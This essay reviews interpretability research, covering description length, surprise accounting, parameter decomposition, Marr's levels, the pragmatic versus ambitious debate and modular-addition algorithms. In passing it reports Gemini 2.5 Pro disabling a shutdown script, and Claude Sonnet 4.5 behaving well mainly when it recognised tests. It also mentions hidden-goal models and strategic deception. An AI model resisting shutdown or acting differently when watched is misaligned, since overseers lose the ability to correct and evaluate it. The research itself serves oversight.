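The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded Gross and colleagues' project, doubts that proofs will ever work for large networks. Its paper *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise* explains why and proposes reasoning about networks the way mathematicians reason about the digits of π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of those digits are zeros, but mathematicians expect it because they know of no pattern that would make zeros more or less common. Similarly, a heuristic explanation assumes that parts of a network are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a relation between them,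 and it can be corrected if someone later finds one. ARC wrote a heuristic explanation for the largest-number network, roughly following the cubic proof but estimating the errors instead of assuming the worst. Its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees were.

Without a proof, ARC needs another way to tell good explanations from bad ones. Its answer, surprise accounting, resembles the two-part code:

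total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

ARC's example is a small electronic circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. Its two halves, each built from seven AND and OR gates plus some NOT gates, feed into a final OR gate. The circuit looks random, but its output is true for all 256 possible input combinations. Someone with no explanation would give each output an even chance of being true, so 256 true outputs amount to 256 bits of surprise.

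An observer might then notice that the last gate is an OR. Stating this takes one bit, because the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs gives "true" three-quarters of the time, which reduces the surprise of each output to log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits. The observer next compares the two halves and finds that the NOT gates follow a regular pattern at 15 pairs of matching positions, which takes 15 bits to state. Wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR, which takes another 7 bits.

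| What the observer has noticed | Bits for the explanation | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates also match | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates are also swapped | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The complete explanation is that the two halves always give opposite answers. If one half computes "A and B", the other computes "not A, or not B", so one of the two must be true. Here the best explanation is also a proof, although ARC does not generally require explanations to be proofs.

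On the compression view, "the output is always true" would be a nearly perfect description of this circuit, because it takes a few bits to state and has no exceptions. In surprise accounting, that statement is the fact to be explained, and the observer can reduce the surprise only by pointing to features of the circuit that make the output likely.

The table also shows why good explanations can be hard to find. The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to describe and saves barely more than that, so someone looking for quick savings might discard it, although it is an essential step towards the full explanation. ARC suggests judging when to stop looking by comparing the total surprise with the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour. The circuit's designer filled in one half at random and copied its negation into the other, so there was no further structure to find.

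Surprise accounting also works sensibly for lookup tables. If a network has memorised unrelated facts, and no other explanation has a lower total surprise, ARC accepts a table as a good enough explanation. A table would be good enough for the addition network early in training, but not once it had learned to add.

The bit counts depend on what the observer already expects. ARC treated each gate's type as a coin toss, but an engineer who knew that such circuits usually end in an OR would count noticing one as less than a bit. Nobody can check every input to a large network to establish the fact that needs explaining, so ARC suggests starting from a sample. The 23-bit explanation would probably still be the best one for someone who knew only that the circuit's output was true on at least 99% of inputs, and it shows that the output is true on the rest too. But the example was built to have a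 neat answer, and when ARC described the method, it was still designing algorithms to find such explanations in real networks.

### Short descriptions of activations

Other researchers have built description length into tools for analysing networks. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to approximate the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. Training usually minimises the approximation error plus a penalty for the number of features used. Researchers hope that each feature will represent something recognisable, such as a topic or a grammatical form.

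The number of active features is a poor measure of a description's length, because picking a feature from a longer list takes more bits. Suppose one autoencoder describes an activation with 10 features from a list of 1,000, and another uses 8 from a list of a million, with the same error. Naming a feature takes about 10 bits with the short list and 20 with the long one. If recording its strength takes another 8 bits, the first description needs about 180 bits and the second about 224, so the first is shorter even though it uses more features. In the extreme case, the list is again a lookup table, with one feature for every recorded activation, and a single feature is enough to describe any of them.

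In 2024, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey proposed choosing sparse autoencoders by minimum description length, counting the bits needed to communicate the activations to within a given error. On images of handwritten digits, this favoured features for line segments over features for whole memorised digits or tiny fragments. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, say this criterion discourages splitting one useful feature into many narrow ones, gives a principled way to choose the number of features, and makes the resulting explanation unique.

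Activations are the results of a network's computation, and a short description of them need not explain how the network produces or uses them. Some of the features that an autoencoder finds have little effect on the network's output. Minimum description length (MDL) can make a list of features more compact without showing that they affect the output.

### Short descriptions of weights

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) applies the same principle to a network's weights. Its method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, splits the weights into components that each have the same shape as the whole network and can spread over many neurons and layers. One component might store the fact that the sky is blue. Deleting it should change the network's answer to a question about the sky but not to one about cooking.

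The method adjusts the components to meet three requirements at once. First, they must add up to the original weights, so the method penalises the squared difference between the weights θ and the sum of the components P_c. Second, only a few components should be needed for any one input. For each input x, the researchers estimate which components contributed most, run the network with only those, and penalise any change in its output. Third, each active component should be simple, and the measure of its complexity is

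Σ_l rank(P_c,l),

where l runs over the layers. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it acts, so a component scores well if it does one thing in few places. (In practice the researchers use a smoother quantity that is easier to minimise.)

This description length is calculated for each input, not for the network as a whole. A neuron-by-neuron description would be perfectly accurate, as Braun and colleagues note, but it would be unnecessarily long and would describe unrelated functions together when they share a neuron.

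They tested the method on three toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. The first represents more input features than it has dimensions, the second computes more functions than it has neurons, and the third spreads such functions over several layers. In each case the components matched the known mechanisms with a small error. These are fair first tests, since a method that failed them would not be worth pursuing. However, the method required too much computation for realistic networks.

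A successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, reduced the computation the method needed by using small pieces of single matrices, and tested them by deleting random combinations. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) searched for the combinations of deletions that do the most damage, because two pieces can cancel each other out. Deleting both then leaves the output unchanged, so both look unnecessary, but deleting either one alone would change it. If a piece plays no part in an answer, the researchers should be able to delete all or part of it, alongside any other unneeded pieces, without affecting the output. They also penalized pieces that were active too often, because such a piece may be doing two unrelated jobs.

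They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and got just under 10,000 working pieces, of which the model needed about 205 for a typical word. Many had recognisable roles. For example, two pieces in one layer together detect "it" followed by a linking verb such as "is". They also rewrote by hand the part of the model involved in predicting emotions, and the model's behaviour changed predictably.

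The table shows how well the model predicted text with different pieces in place. The last column converts each loss, a measure of prediction error, into the share of the original model's training needed to reach it.

| What runs | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, with the others partly deleted at random | 2.84 | 27% |
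| Needed pieces only | 2.94 | 12% |

The small differences in loss correspond to a large gap in ability. With only the pieces the method marks as needed, the model predicts text about as well as the original did an eighth of the way through training. This is better than it sounds, since the equivalent figure for replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a very large sparse autoencoder was 10%.

The pieces also failed the hardest version of the deletion test, in which a program searches for harmful deletions among the supposedly unneeded pieces. The model's predictions shifted moderately after a 20-step search and about 30 times as much after a 160-step search. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition need not survive every possible attack, but they say this decomposition is clearly not robust to the longer search.

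The method greatly shortens the account of a single prediction but has not yet produced a short account of the whole model. Each piece takes between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers to write down, depending on its matrix. The 205 pieces needed for a typical word take between 0.3 and 0.8 million numbers, or 1% to 3% of the 28 million weights in the decomposed matrices. But all the working pieces together take between 15 and 38 million numbers, which is about as many as the weights they describe. To identify the pieces that a new input needs, the researchers also use another network, which has over 500 million weights by the dimensions they report.

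### Short but wrong, or short but unreadable

An account of a mechanism can be short because it leaves out something important. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list virtues for comparing explanations, drawn from several philosophers of science, so that researchers do not rely on length alone. An explanation must first satisfy their definition of mechanistic interpretability, which excludes rules that only relate inputs to outputs. In comparing the remaining explanations, they give most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary.

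They measure fruitfulness by the probability that an explanation gives to observations its author hadn't yet seen. This guards against explanations fitted too closely to the original data. They also credit an explanation for connecting observations. Suppose an explanation gives each of two coin flips a 50% chance of coming up heads, but implies that they always match. The chance of two heads is then 50%, not the 25% it would be if the flips were independent, and the explanation gets one bit of credit for the connection. Most accounts of circuits do badly on this measure, because researchers usually study one circuit at a time and seldom ask how circuits share parts.

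An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit improves the score

log P(data | E) − k(E),

where k is its complexity. The physicist David Deutsch proposed the idea as a defence against theories that people can patch to fit anything. If k counts bits, however, this score is the two-part sum with its sign reversed. An explanation that is hard to vary is therefore one that no small edit can shorten overall. As long as the data are only the network's answers, (a + b) mod 113 passes easily.

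Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of an explanation's simplicity: the number of things it mentions, the bits needed to state it, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank explanations differently, as they did for the two autoencoders, and the researchers consider it an open question which one is right for interpretability. They rate compact proofs highly because the method tests accuracy and simplicity together, though nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger networks.

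A faithful account can also be short without helping anyone understand the network. Much like Wilkenfeld, Ayonrinde and Jaburi count only compressions that help people understand, which excludes zip files. This restriction is surely right, but it relies on the notion of understanding that description length was supposed to clarify. They also say that their field depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that people can understand the algorithms in networks that generalise. If the conjecture is false for some network, nobody might be able to follow the shortest faithful description of that network.

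Proof length has the same weakness. Even the sub-cubic proof requires two million operations, which no one reads. People read the argument that the program is sound, which Gross and colleagues leave out of the length because it is so short. Their measure is the amount of checking left for a computer once people have contributed what they know. This is a reasonable sign of how useful that knowledge is, but not of how much people have to keep in mind.

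This view also doesn't always determine which of two accounts is better. The cubic proof guarantees 95.3% accuracy but takes 34 million operations, while the sub-cubic proof takes 2 million but guarantees only 70.2%. Surprise accounting avoids this tradeoff by measuring both explanation and remaining surprise in bits, but it assumes that a bit of one is worth exactly a bit of the other. An engineer who has to certify the network would choose the tighter guarantee, while a teacher who wants students to see how the network finds the largest number might prefer the account behind the shorter proof.

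## The view that it depends on what the understanding is for

An engineer certifying a network and a teacher explaining it to students have different questions, so each can be right to prefer a different account. On the purpose view, what counts as understanding always depends on the question in this way. The addition rule is enough for someone who only wants to predict the network's answers, but not for someone who has to make the network add modulo 97.

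Stated so loosely, the view makes understanding too easy, because people can always choose a purpose that suits what they already know. Its defenders need an independent way to sort the questions people ask about a system and to say what would answer each one. Several of them use a scheme from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision.

### Three levels of the same network

In *Vision* (1982), Marr distinguished three levels of analysis for information-processing systems. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents information and what steps it takes, and the implementation level covers which physical parts carry out those steps. A cash register, for example, adds prices, and it could do so using decimal or binary numbers and gears or silicon circuits.

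This example comes from He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who recommend Marr's levels for research on neural networks. They also show how questions about deception in a language model change from one level to the next.

| Level | The addition network | A language model that deceives people |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | It adds modulo 113, because training penalised every other answer | What function does the deception serve, and which inputs lead to it? |
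| Algorithmic | It turns the numbers into angles and adds the angles | How does the model represent the truth and the intention to deceive? |
| Implementation | Particular weights produce the angles, and particular activations hold them | Which layers and units carry out the steps? |

Angles can be used for arithmetic if the numbers from 0 to 112 are spaced evenly around a circle, about 3.19 degrees apart. The number 100 is then at 318.6 degrees and 50 is at 159.3. Their angles add up to 477.9 degrees, which is 117.9 degrees past a full turn, the position of 37. The real network uses several circles, with the numbers in a different order on each.

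A compact predictive rule answers half of the computational question, since it describes what the network computes but not why. He and colleagues think a complete understanding requires all three of Marr's levels, although a single study may be able to cover only one. The levels therefore support the claim that people ask different questions about the same network, but they don't show that someone who can answer one of those questions understands the network.

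### The bird before the feather

Marr compared studying neurons to understand perception with studying feathers to understand flight. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, 2017) develops the comparison, pointing out that bats fly without feathers and that a researcher who had only an ostrich feather would be unlikely to discover that flight exists. The paper argues that it is better to notice first that birds fly, then that they do so by flapping their wings, and only then to ask what the feathers contribute.

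Neuroscientists can now switch chosen neurons on and off with light and watch what an animal does. Krakauer and colleagues object that knowing how to cause a behaviour is not the same as understanding it. They think researchers should usually analyse the behaviour first. Their best evidence comes from research on fish.

Weakly electric fish surround themselves with an electric field and find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in it. When two fish discharge at the same frequency, they change their frequencies to avoid jamming each other. Researchers traced the circuit for this response from the senses to the muscles, and afterwards they typically studied the fish by distorting the field across the whole body. Later researchers tracked fish as they hunted and calculated the signals prey would produce. Prey distorts only a small part of the field. When experimenters imitated these small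 distortions, they found a filtering system in the hindbrain that treats them differently from large ones, which the fish interpret as signals from other fish. Neuroscientists had missed this mechanism in a well-studied animal because they had not looked closely enough at how it hunts.

Behaviour can also suggest what to look for. Barn owls can tell in the dark whether a sound comes from the left or the right. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed that an animal could do this by comparing when the sound reaches each ear. Signals from each ear would travel along nerve paths with different delays to cells that respond only when both arrive together, so the cell that responds would indicate the direction. Researchers who knew what to look for then found much of this arrangement in the owl's brain, but gerbils solve the same problem with a different algorithm.

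These cases support studying behaviour first, but they don't show that behaviour is enough. Researchers had to examine the fish's hindbrain to find the filter, and they couldn't have learned from the owl's accuracy alone that it doesn't use the gerbil's method. Krakauer and colleagues also deny that describing a behaviour amounts to understanding it. They want behavioural experiments to reveal the separate processes that make up a behaviour, which a rule such as (a + b) mod 113 doesn't do.

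### Belief or mere acceptance?

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) apply this argument to language models. They start from practical questions, such as when people can trust a model and how to steer it. Some researchers hope to answer these questions by finding beliefs inside the model. These researchers train a probe to tell true statements, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican", from false ones, and take its success on new statements as evidence that the model represents truth.

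Other properties could produce the same result. Most true statements in such a list are also widely believed by experts, so the probe might be detecting expert belief rather than truth.

Friedman and Duede's main objection uses the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it. For example, a nurse may treat every blood sample as infected, accepting this for the purposes of her work without believing it. Acceptance guides action, can apply to many subjects and has to be fairly consistent, so an inner state that passes the usual tests for belief might be acceptance instead. Philosophers tell the two apart by changing the circumstances, because what a person accepts depends on what is at stake, while beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one situation to another. Friedman and Duede argue that current probes are too coarse to detect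 this difference.

The objection works against a probe that researchers test on one fixed list of statements. But researchers could also take readings from the probe while they raise and lower the stakes. Friedman and Duede say that designing data for this would be a research task in itself, which suggests it would be hard but not that it is impossible. Their argument shows that researchers have to vary the situation, whether they observe outputs or activations. It gives no reason to think outputs are the better evidence.

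Friedman and Duede concede that work on mechanisms is worth pursuing and may produce important results, although they don't expect it to provide the largest part of our understanding. As an example of what behaviour can reveal, they cite experiments in which models stated an opinion, debated the issue or read about it, and then answered again. The models' opinions shifted significantly, and their choices also shifted. Another finding is that models' fabricated statements tend to read more like stories than their accurate ones do, so a reader might check story-like answers more carefully. Both results are compact predictive rules that anyone can use without deciding, as an interpretationist would, whether the model has beliefs. Friedman and Duede accept that behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another, and regard the resulting slow progress as appropriate caution.

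### Judging an account by what people can do with it

Engineers often judge an account of a network by whether it helps them do something. Hendrycks and Hiscott, in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), argue that accounts built up from neurons and circuits rarely help. They think people who study large networks should begin with large-scale patterns, just as meteorologists study the weather without following every molecule in the air. They also doubt that anyone could reduce the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights fill terabytes, to a paragraph. Any summary short enough to grasp would leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

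This argument counts against compact predictive rules as much as against short accounts of a mechanism, because a paragraph about a model's outputs would leave out exceptions too. If the argument is right, no short account of a large model is complete, though one could still be good enough for a particular purpose.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record. The sentences that most activated one neuron in BERT, an early language model, followed a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when researchers used different texts. Other researchers spent months finding the components involved in a single task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and those components did less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent".

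That is too harsh. Some of their examples are saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly most affect a network's output. Barez and colleagues class these separately from mechanistic interpretability. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, writes that the number of successes is rising fast. Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to study the inside of networks, but they favour representation engineering, which identifies and alters patterns of activity across many neurons without tracing the circuits that produce them.

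Neel Nanda, who led the research on the addition network, now runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind that has moved in a similar direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and his colleagues announced that they had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering. They now pick a goal that matters for future AI systems, try the simplest methods first, and measure progress on a proxy task, a related task they can test on today's models.

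In one of their cases, the researchers gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before it could finish them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script. They read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They did not examine any activations, because they had already found the cause and a remedy.

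The team had less success with sparse autoencoders. They spent much of 2024 trying to make these tools describe activations more accurately with fewer features, and they now say this work taught them little about whether the tools were useful. They learned more by testing predictions. For instance, they expected a classifier built from a few understandable features to handle unfamiliar data better, but it mostly did not. Sparse autoencoders were useful, however, for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

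A proxy task can test understanding directly. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged others to find it. The researchers also warn that a method can do well on a proxy task for the wrong reason. For example, a lie detector that only flags the words "I should lie now" in a model's writing would score highly on a test full of such admissions but miss strategic deception.

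### The case for reverse-engineering

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the older ambition a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares behavioural testing to looking for a bug by making a program print messages as it runs. Each message gives a little information, and together they can mislead. A debugger, which lets the programmer inspect the program while it runs, can expose several mistaken assumptions at once. Gao thinks understanding mechanisms would help most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a model might be either scheming against its developers or cooperating with them.

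He also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones. People who fix software by changing settings until it works don't know when the fault will come back. If researchers know why a safety method works, they have a better chance of predicting which changes will break it.

Gao offers some evidence of progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. His team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, they did this in new models they had trained to have few connections, so they have not yet explained an existing model this way. Gao acknowledges that every current technique scores zero on the strictest tests in his field, and that full understanding may be impossible.

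A reply below Gao's essay argues that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Someone who considered only the details relevant to one question could not be certain of the answer without also showing that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it.

Others worry more about what researchers will stop looking for than about whether full understanding is possible. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh argues that a method can improve a score without teaching anyone how a model works, and that a discovery about a model may not improve any score. Methods that look inside a network take extra effort and have to compete with simpler methods that don't look inside. If scores decide which projects continue, researchers will keep whatever scores best, including tools that explain nothing. His example is a system from the AI company Anthropic that translates activations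 into ordinary sentences. Its developers say it could describe thoughts that the activations do not contain.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be useful. Another replies that most progress comes from small improvements. Both claims can be true, but they don't determine how much a field should invest in work with no measurable benefit.

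An experiment that Nanda and his colleagues use to support their programme shows how the two approaches depend on each other. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing tests fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Researchers compared its activations on a pair of prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, the rate of misbehaviour rose to roughly 8%.

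This took very little knowledge of the model, and much more elaborate methods did no better. But several other directions also stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it misbehave. Finding the true rate therefore requires knowing whether a change removed the model's awareness of being tested, failed to remove it, or disturbed something else. The proxy task can't be used to determine this, because the answer depends on what the change did inside the model.

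### Trusting people and medicines

People rely on many things they can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that drivers often can't say why they chose one parking space over the next, yet other people trust them to drive. If a good track record is enough in these cases, it might be enough for AI systems.

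A medicine's track record comes from controlled trials, in which researchers compare patients who take the drug with similar patients who don't, so they can attribute the difference in outcomes to the drug. The result applies to later patients because the pills contain the same compound and human bodies work in much the same way. Predicting a person's behaviour from their record relies on similar facts. People change slowly, and anyone who hires a driver already knows a great deal about how people generally behave. People behave better when watched, though, which is one reason an employer trusts years of ordinary work more than an interview.

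A widely used AI model can quickly build up a large record of routine tasks, and researchers can repeat a test on an exact copy of it, which they can't do with a person. This is a good reason to rely on one version of a model for tasks like those it has already done. The record is weaker evidence about a new version, because further training may have changed the model in ways nobody has observed. Even the same version may act differently after a long conversation, as in the experiments on changing opinions. Unlike a pill in a trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could often tell that it was being tested. As with medicines, a good record may also be too short to include rare failures.

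The comparison also concerns trust more than understanding. Patients with Parkinson's disease lose brain cells that produce dopamine, and their movements become slow. Drugs that raise dopamine partly reverse the slowing for a time. Krakauer and colleagues say these facts do not explain why a lack of dopamine slows movement. Experiments on how patients move suggested that they had lost some of their unconscious motivation to move quickly, which led other researchers to find cells in mice that affect the vigour of movement. Doctors could reasonably prescribe the drugs before this work, but they could not have explained why the drugs helped. A defender of the purpose view should therefore say that a track record can make understanding unnecessary for some purposes, not that it is a kind of understanding.

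### Matching the account to the question

The purpose view still needs standards, since people with a good purpose can accept an account that doesn't serve it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, suggest how to set them. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between asking what predicts a behaviour, what changes it, and what would have changed it in one particular case. These questions get progressively harder, and evidence that answers one doesn't settle the next. For a language model that refuses harmful requests, a probe shows only what predicts refusal, while changing the activations shows what changes it, at least for the prompts tested. Establishing what would have made the model refuse one particular request that it granted is harder still.

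On this version of the view, a person's purpose determines which question they are asking, but not whether an answer is correct. A compact predictive rule therefore fully answers some questions about a network and does not answer others at all.

| What someone wants to do | The account they need | For the addition network | For a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast a routine answer | A compact predictive rule that has held on similar inputs | (a + b) mod 113 | "It names the capital of the country in the prompt" |
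| Repair a fault | An account of what causes the fault, tested by changing that cause; if the repair has to be made inside the network, a mechanistic account of the faulty part | If it answered 0 whenever a was 7, more training on those questions might help, but a direct repair would require knowing which weights to change | A clearer prompt was enough to stop Gemini from disabling the shutdown script in the team's tests |
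| Rule out a rare failure | A check of every possible input, or an account of the mechanism complete enough to exclude hidden exceptions | Run all 12,769 questions | Checking every input is infeasible, and nobody has a complete enough account |

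## Whether outputs reveal how a network computes them

If only one mechanism could produce a given set of answers, a person with a perfect predictive rule could in principle infer the mechanism from the answers. The compression view and the mechanism view would then differ much less. Block's machine shows that two different mechanisms could give the same answers, but nobody could build it. Training might still lead every network that learns a task to the same solution. Interpretability researchers call this idea the universality hypothesis, and much of the debate about it concerns modular addition.

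### Adding by combining waves

Earlier sections described the addition network as placing numbers on circles and adding their angles. In the full algorithm that Nanda and colleagues propose, each circle has a frequency k, which is the number of full turns the numbers from 0 to 112 make around it. Write w_k for 2πk/113, so that a sits at the angle x = w_k a and b at the angle y = w_k b. The network represents a by cos x and sin x, the coordinates of a point on the circle, and represents b in the same way. It then finds the cosine of the combined angle, x + y = w_k(a + b), from

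cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and the sine from a matching formula. Finally, it gives each possible answer c the score

score(c) = Σ_k α_k cos(w_k(a + b − c)),

where α_k is the weight of frequency k. A cosine is never more than 1, and every cosine in the sum equals 1 when c is the correct answer.

The network they studied uses five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With only one circle, the correct answer would score 1 and its two neighbours on the circle would score 0.998, so a tiny error could change the result. With all five circles weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and no other answer scores more than about 2.6. For 100 + 50, the correct answer is 37 and the highest-scoring wrong answers are 21 and 53.

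This formula explains 95% of the variation in the network's 1.44 million scores. When the researchers removed the five frequencies from the network, its performance fell to chance, while removing all the others instead improved it slightly. The formula is also a compact predictive rule, and is much more informative than (a + b) mod 113 because it predicts all 113 scores for each question.

The correct answers do not determine which frequencies a network uses. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that if the weights of a similar network are set by hand to waves of any chosen nonzero frequencies, the probability that it adds correctly approaches 1 as the network gets wider. For addition modulo 113, there are 56 distinct nonzero frequencies, and so about 3.8 million ways to choose five. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), the random starting weights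 determine which frequencies a network ends up using. Someone who knows only the answers therefore lacks about 22 bits of information about the mechanism, and would need that information to remove the mechanism from the network.

These may be only different settings of one algorithm, so a better test is whether networks that give the same answers ever compute them in different steps.

### Clocks and pizzas

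Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of network to add modulo 59. One was a standard one-layer transformer. In the other, they fixed the attention so that both numbers always received equal weight. They concluded that the first network adds angles, as Nanda and colleagues described, and called this the clock algorithm. They called the second network's method the pizza algorithm.

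On an ordinary clock face, the clock algorithm adds 11 and 3 by adding their angles, which gives 2. The pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint of the straight line between 11 and 3, which lies inside the face, in the direction of 1. The midpoints for 12 + 2, 11 + 3, 9 + 5 and every other pair that adds up to 2 all fall on the line that joins 1 and 7. Each possible answer has its own line, so the face divides into thin slices, and the network only has to find the slice that contains the midpoint. This is easier than adding angles for a network that cannot use attention to multiply, because it requires averages and absolute values but no products.

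On a single circle, the two algorithms give a candidate answer c these scores:

clock: cos(w_k(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| × cos(w_k(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is the distance of the halfway point from the centre. It doesn't depend on c, so it scales every candidate's score equally and doesn't change their order unless it is zero.

| Sum on a twelve-hour clock | Clock score for the correct answer, 2 | Pizza score for the correct answer, 2 |
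|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 + 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 11 + 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 1 | 0 |

The last row shows the pizza algorithm's weakness. The pairs 10 and 4, and 9 and 3, are each opposite on the circle, so both have their halfway point at the centre and the algorithm cannot distinguish them. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. Networks compensate by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. When the researchers kept only one circle in the pizza network, it answered 32.8% of questions correctly. With three circles, the pizza network answered 91.4% correctly and the clock network answered all of them correctly.

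Whether outputs reveal the algorithm a network used depends partly on what counts as an output. A complete table of correct answers would not identify the algorithm, but the network's scores for all 59 possible answers contain evidence. When the pizza network was reduced to one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%. These scores can rule out the clock algorithm, but not every other mechanism, because a large enough table could store the same scores.

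### One algorithm or several?

More recently, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) dispute how different these networks are. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one procedure, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. This theorem lets people identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the number down to a group, and only one number belongs to both groups.

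A prime number such as 59 cannot be split in this way, but McCracken and colleagues think networks do something similar. Each frequency narrows the answer to numbers that are near one another on its circle, and a few frequencies together leave only one. In networks with trained number representations or more than one hidden layer, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as their theory predicts. McCracken and colleagues also replaced the inputs of first-layer neurons with simple waves in networks of many designs, and accuracy generally held up.

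These networks share a template. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures, and they accept that "very different pizza or clock circuits" could implement the template. Their result is compatible with Zhong and colleagues' finding if the two groups use "algorithm" for descriptions at different levels of detail.

In a follow-up paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues make the stronger claim that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. They downloaded the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained and examined the neurons for one frequency together. If the first network used the clock algorithm, the inputs to these neurons should have formed the rim of a circle. In both networks they formed a filled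 disc, the set of halfway points that the pizza algorithm uses.

They also prove a theorem that excludes clocks, but it assumes that each first-layer neuron receives the sum of two waves, one depending on a and the other on b. A clock needs the product of such waves, so the argument depends mostly on their evidence that real neurons fit the assumption. Networks whose first layers share this form could still differ in later steps, and Zhong and colleagues did measure different scores.

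Even in this analysis, the researchers found more than one shape. A network that received the two numbers side by side, instead of added together, formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The researchers group the torus with the disc because the disc is a flattened torus, but describing the torus takes four dimensions and describing the disc takes two.

Networks can also implement the same algorithm with very different numbers of neurons. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) describes networks trained to add modulo 31, with variations in how training adjusted the weights. All the networks that learned to add used waves, but a standard training method concentrated the computation in the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer. When every neuron received a learning signal of the same size, the figure rose to 254. Accuracy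 on new questions was similar, at 99.8% with the standard method and 97.6% with equal signals.

This difference matters to an engineer in ways that a table of correct sums would not reveal. The spread-out networks tolerated the deletion of neurons better. The concentrated networks could lose more neurons to deliberate pruning, and they learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by drawing on neurons they had hardly used before.

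Whether two networks have "the same mechanism" depends on how much detail a person cares about. Almost any two trained networks differ if described in enough detail, and all networks that add modulo 113 are alike if described coarsely enough. This supports the purpose view, but it doesn't help someone who has only the outputs, because on each of these accounts the outputs leave out something about the network's internals that an engineer could use.

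### Two accounts of how networks combine shuffles

In the case of clocks and pizzas, researchers disagree about whether two networks work differently. A related dispute is about which of two explanations of the same kind of network is right. It involves mathematical groups, which are sets of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five cards. Researchers train a network to take two rearrangements and name the single one that has the same effect as performing both.

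Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that such networks extend the method for modular addition. The network represents each shuffle a by a grid of numbers, or matrix, ρ(a), chosen so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining shuffles. It then scores each candidate c by

tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹),

where tr adds up the numbers on the diagonal. This is largest when c is the combined shuffle. If the operations are rotations of a circle instead of shuffles, the expression equals 2 cos(w_k(a + b − c)), which is Nanda and colleagues' score for one frequency, doubled.

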